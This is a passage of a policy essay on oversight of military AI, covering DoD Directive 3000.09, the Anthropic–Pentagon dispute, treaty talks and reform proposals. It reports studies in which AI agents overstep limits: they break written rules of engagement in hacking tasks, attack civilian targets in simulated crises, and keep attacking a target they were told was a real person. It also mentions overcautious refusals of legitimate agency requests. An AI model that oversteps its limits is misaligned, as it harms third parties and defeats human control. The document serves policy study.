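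Models can also behave differently over a long crisis than in a single answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, each with six imaginary countries controlled by the same model. Each crisis lasted 14 turns, and a country could take up to three main actions per turn. Gemini 2.5 attacked a civilian target at least once in 17% of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 67%. Such attacks became more common over time, occurring on 2.5% of the first four turns and 25% of the last five.

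This is weak evidence about obedience, because the instructions did not mention the law of war or any rules of engagement. Strikes also made up half of the 30 actions on the menu, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. Even Llama's average of 3.5 civilian strikes per crisis was a small share of the roughly 250 actions available. Drinkall's results are better evidence that the choice of model partly determines who gets attacked when nobody gives an order.

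### Written limits under pressure

The most direct test of obedience comes from computer security, where "rules of engagement" are the limits a client sets when it hires someone to test its systems by attacking them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI agents 30 tasks that they could complete only by breaking the written limits, so an obedient agent would have to stop and fail. The researchers also ran each task without limits to see whether the agent could complete it.

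| Model | Tasks completed without limits | Runs that respected the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 68% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 61% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 76% |

The agents broke the limits in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. In 227 of these, they delivered information they could have obtained only by breaking the limits. An AI judge identified the other 331, but a human check suggested that the judge was too strict in about a quarter of them, which would lower the total to roughly a third of all runs.

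This comes close to comparing different machines under the same orders, and the machine made a big difference. Opus respected the limits about twice as often as Sonnet, although it was also better at the tasks. Trinity's high score is less impressive, because it could rarely complete the tasks anyway. Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each set of limits both as a casual message and as a formal document with a section headed "Rules of Engagement", and overall the agents broke the two versions about equally often.

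But orders clearly had an effect. Opus completed 81% of the tasks without limits and only 9% with them. The test also makes the agents look worse than they might be in practice, because it left them no legitimate way to succeed, whereas a drone can usually find another target. On the other hand, the agents could still hold back after breaking the limits, which a weapon can't do once it has fired. In 46 runs, an agent broke the limits and found the information but did not hand it over, in some cases apparently because it had recognised its mistake.

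The tasks also looked like a hacking exercise, so an agent may have guessed that it was being tested. Caldwell and colleagues can't say whether that would make it more careful or less. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) found that telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate in a replayed cyber test.

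Armies can't count on AI companies to catch such problems before a model goes on sale. Opinio Juris points out that the companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether to release a model don't cover international law or military decisions.

### Who can fix a brittle machine?

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Software is brittle if it works well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly in others, and opaque if even its makers can't trace why it gave a particular answer. An operator can correct a mistake only after noticing it. Crews learned to recognise some signs that older software was failing, but a trained model may give no warning, and then more operator training won't help much. An enemy can also cause mistakes, for instance by corrupting the data the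 model learns from. The group therefore wants the government to certify such systems before buying them.

Many states accept part of this argument. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes an emerging consensus that developers must consider the law of war at the design stage. It also warns against expecting too much of AI that is supposed to be "lawful by design".

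A commander can avoid the consequences of a fault without repairing it. Because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, when or where, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends limiting its targets, area and running time, using it only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians away, and having a person supervise it who can step in. Of these measures, only supervision requires time and a working link during the attack. A classifier that confuses buses with army trucks does little harm to civilians if the weapon is used only in the middle of an ocean. Commanders can also refuse to use a weapon, as Pentagon leaders did with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System.

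I find this reply convincing for weapons whose faults are known.

The commander's control is weaker when nobody knows where the machine fails. Suppose the Harpy-like munition searches for two hours and there is one harmless transmitter per 10,000 square kilometres per hour. If the seeker mistakes 5% of harmless transmitters for targets, a commander who will accept one wrong attack per thousand flights can search 100 square kilometres. If the seeker has never been tested or used in this kind of terrain and the true rate could be as high as 30%, the commander has to plan for 30% and can search only about 17 square kilometres. The weapon may hardly be worth launching for so small an area, and a commander who badly needs the radar destroyed will be tempted to assume 5%.

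## Where do laws and policies place oversight, and where should it sit?

Directive 3000.09 tries to keep unreliable autonomous weapons away from American commanders, mainly by requiring other officials to examine them first.

US policy does not require a "human in the loop" for each attack, though Horowitz points out that many people believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, and the department lets senior officials approve weapons that operate without human supervision.

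### Two reviews for one weapon

Suppose a company designs a loitering munition that finds and attacks mobile missile launchers by itself, and the US Army wants it. Under the Department of Defense directive, the Army must submit the weapon to senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to approve it before formal development starts. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place, and all three have to approve it again. They check, among other things:

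| Subject | Before formal development | Before the weapon enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the machine, its displays, the doctrine and the training allow it |
| Testing | The developer plans realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have taken place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
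| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the review |

Before the weapon enters service, the officials approve a combination of machine, doctrine and training for a particular use. If the Army later changes the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings so much that they "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again. The directive doesn't say how much difference is substantial, and a working group can advise only when a service asks. A programme manager in a hurry could decide that farmland is similar enough to the desert where the munition passed its tests to need no new approval.

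The directive requires the munition to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator, and if jamming has cut the link, it can only stop. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a nine-hour search of 1,600 square kilometres complies if the commander intended it. In the formula r × A × T × p, commanders are free to choose the area A and the time T, and engineers must make the weapon stay within them.

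The directive does not limit p either. It requires testers to try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test later software changes. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and it says this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. Three officials could therefore approve a munition that misidentifies one harmless vehicle in twenty if they thought the mission was worth it.

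Once the munition is in service, combatant commanders must use it in ways consistent with its design, testing, training and approval, as well as the law of war and the rules of engagement. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could both submit weapons for approval and use them if Congress grants the buying powers that Vincent reported its planners want.

### What escapes the senior reviews

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the two senior reviews:

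- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction to equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means such as jamming, again against equipment.

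Weapons in all four exempt categories still need testing and legal review, and a commander who wants to use one outside its exemption needs the senior officials' approval. Treating defensive weapons differently is reasonable, since ships need protection from missiles. But the exemption would probably have covered the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. A drone that could pick its own targets can apparently skip the senior reviews if the military intends it to attack only targets that a person has selected. Anduril's Altius may be one such drone. If a commander later wants to use the autonomous capability, the directive requires approval, but the unit already has the drones by then.

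The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to publish it. The general rules on design, testing and law still apply under a waiver. Everyone who takes part in a review or a waiver works for the defense secretary, so nobody outside the Pentagon has to approve either one.

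### The missing revision

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. The 90-day deadline in President Trump's June 2026 order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), had passed by the end of September. The Pentagon had published no revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Officials may have a draft, or may have issued unpublished guidance. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

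Even a small change in wording could affect which weapons need senior review. In Just Security, Tan argued for updating the definitions because officials and experts can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a new definition of "semi-autonomous" included drones that hunt down the scattered members of a tank formation, those drones would no longer need senior review, even if the drones themselves were unchanged.

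Congress could prevent the Pentagon from changing some of the rules on its own by writing them into law. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved such provisions in the 2027 defense bill. They bind nobody unless both houses pass them in a final text that becomes law. Laws take longer to change than directives, which would protect a good rule from a defense secretary who dislikes it but also make a badly drafted definition harder to correct.

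The reviews need staff as well as rules. An audit in October 2026 found that only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office were filled. The directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with the department's principles for responsible AI, so the vacancies could delay reviews or make them superficial. However, the audit figure measures only staffing, so it isn't evidence that any particular weapon escaped proper scrutiny.

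### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disputed whether a supplier may impose limits that US policy does not. Anthropic had provided versions of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows an autonomous weapon that passes both reviews.

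Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because using the act implies that the company is essential to national security, while the designation implies that it is a danger.

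Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors, suppliers and partners not to work with the company (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

The government's case rests on who has the authority to decide how the country fights. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a supplier holding "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. A general who plans an attack around a model also needs to know that it won't stop working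 halfway through because the supplier disapproves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. He wrote that the company's limits on Claude's use came from its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto.

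However, the limit was a written rule that worked only if the military obeyed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon's version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but it could not block anything based on those scores, and Anthropic could not read them. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports.

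A model can also refuse requests because of its training, which is a design constraint, and the government's worry is better founded here. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic intended the refusals. But similar refusals during an air campaign could be serious, whatever the contract's terms.

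Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and the orders to agencies and contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

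The majority's other concern was that AI models are unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about any supplier's model, and it also supports Anthropic's view that such a model isn't ready to choose whom to kill. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

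Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

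Neither ruling decides whether suppliers should set limits. A company is poorly placed to make the final decision about a weapon, because it can't see the operation and isn't accountable for the war. But it may know more than anyone else about how its model fails. The reviewers could treat a warning like Amodei's as a reason to demand test results. In this case, those results might have settled whether Claude was reliable enough, but not who was entitled to decide.

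### Commanders, lawyers and treaties

International law places much of the responsibility on commanders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine works poorly for machines, because a drone can't commit a crime. A commander who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians is guilty of murder without any need for the doctrine. But if a commander launches a drone in good faith and its software mistakes a bus for an army truck, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. The commander could still face punishment under military law for negligence, and the state may owe compensation if the attack broke the law of war.

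Governments also have a duty before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar legal reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Reviewers need to know how the weapon will behave, which is hard if its makers can't explain its errors or if they plan to retrain it every month.

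The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks these rules are not enough. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The treaty would restrict the rest much as Boulanin and colleagues recommended, including by target, area and running time. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea would probably remain legal, but a drone that hunts for soldiers would not, however accurate it was. Unlike the American directive, the treaty would limit the area and running time a commander may choose.

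Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on mines. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 start negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported wide support halfway through the week of the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that diplomats doubted the United States and Russia would agree to rules.

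At about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the draft text said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports much the same outcome. The states agreed to continue talks until 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the agreement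 a "significant achievement", and that humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a drone's casing can't show whether its software requires an operator to pick the target. An army could also pass an inspection and install the autonomous version the next day. Even so, a ban would give officers a reason to refuse orders to use such weapons and make it harder for companies to advertise them openly.

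### Four proposals

Because no treaty is in sight, the practical options are mostly arrangements that one government can set up alone. Four proposals would put oversight in quite different places.

*Machines Under Command* proposes relying on weapons control statuses, which commanders would tighten where targets are hard to tell apart. A January 2026 proposal from the US Army War College would replace the directive's undefined "appropriate levels" of human judgement with a defined standard for the whole engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to certify AI weapons before buying them. Bondar and Mande of CSIS would extend the directive to software that chooses targets for other weapons.

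| Proposal | Who can see a fault? | Who can correct it in time? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control statuses | The commander sees the surroundings, but few software faults | The commander, within minutes if the link works | The commander who set the status |
| Standard of human judgement | Operators, if they have time and evidence | Operators, before the weapon fires | Whoever made the decision at that stage |
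| Certification before purchase | Testers, in the conditions they test | Engineers, before the weapon enters service | The certifying official, and perhaps the manufacturer |
| Directive extended to targeting software | Testers and the people who monitor its data | Engineers, over days or months | The officials who approved it and the commanders who use it |

Weapons control statuses are the fastest of these tools, and they leave little doubt about who made the decision. Their weakness is that the commander needs to know the machine's error rate. Take the drone that recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for military. Suppose a commander lets it attack without approval only where no more than one attack in twenty should be wrong. With M military and C civilian vehicles in the area, the condition is

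0.01 × C / (0.01 × C + 0.95 × M) ≤ 0.05

which works out to C ≤ 5 × M. So the commander can let the drone act alone as long as there are no more than five civilian vehicles for each military one, which a scout could roughly check. But if the drone has never operated in this region and its real false-alarm rate there is 3%, about 14% of its attacks would be wrong at the same ratio of vehicles. The commander would have followed the rule correctly and still caused nearly three times as many errors as intended. An order can also fail in transmission or in the understanding of the crew, as it did before the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18.

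A standard of human judgement would make the most difference for targeting software, where people formally approve every strike but may barely review it. A specific standard would limit the number of attacks, which a vague duty to use judgement doesn't. It might require an analyst to examine a recent image of each building and spend at least 15 minutes on the check. Twenty analysts could then check 960 targets in 12 hours. If each check had to take at least an hour, they could check only 240, and a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day would need more analysts or a shorter list.

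The objection is that people can satisfy a standard without thinking. An analyst can leave the image on the screen for 15 minutes while doing something else. Responsibility may also be unclear if one person chooses the area, another checks the target, a third approves the strike and a fourth watches the drone, because each can assume that the others would have caught a mistake. For missile defence, the standard would have to cover decisions made beforehand, such as whether to switch on automatic fire.

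Certification is stronger where commanders are weakest, because testers can look for faults that crews would never notice. It takes a great deal of testing, though. If a weapon makes a serious error in a fraction p of its decisions, the chance that n independent trials reveal no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. If the manufacturer updates the software every two weeks and the testers start again each time, they need about 78,000 trials a year. Simulations could supply most of them, but only for situations that the testers anticipated. In wartime, if an enemy changes its jamming and a certified fix would take months, soldiers will probably install an uncertified one.

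It is less clear who would answer for a faulty certificate. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court limited lawsuits against military contractors whose equipment followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications. A contractor gets this protection only if it warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The warning requirement gives companies some reason to disclose their models' weaknesses, but the protection may leave the government with nobody to blame once it has certified a weapon.

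The Department of Defense excludes systems that "are not weapon systems" from its directive, so a program that proposes a thousand targets but doesn't fire weapons can fall outside the rules that apply to a single armed drone. Extending the directive to such programs would close this gap. Some of the existing rules fit the failure at Minab quite well. They require data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and, for weapons that go through the senior reviews, someone to monitor changes in data inputs. Officials following these rules would want to know whether the target database could still list a school as a naval building.

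However, adding targeting software to the directive would not by itself send it to the three senior officials for review. If a person approves each target, the software would probably count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The Pentagon would also have to end the exemption for software that proposes targets in large numbers, or at least for cases where the people reviewing the proposals can't show that they reject bad ones. People would also disagree about what counts as targeting software. A digital map helps officers choose targets, but it would be unreasonable to send every map update to the three officials.

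Of these proposals, extending the directive and narrowing the exemption looks most useful for AI now used in war, because the Pentagon could do it without a new law and it would cover software that influences thousands of strikes. The commander would still have to guess the error rate in a particular valley or town. Certification could supply it if the certificate stated where testers had tried the weapon and how often it erred there. For example, a certificate might record a false-alarm rate below 1% in open country and no tests in towns. The control status could then depend on the certificate, so that the drone would need a person's approval in any town until somebody had tested it in one.

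Under that arrangement, testers would be responsible for any false rate they reported, and a commander would be responsible for the attack if he or she ignored the certificate. The Pentagon would need enough testers with the authority to refuse a weapon, even one that a four-star general wants.
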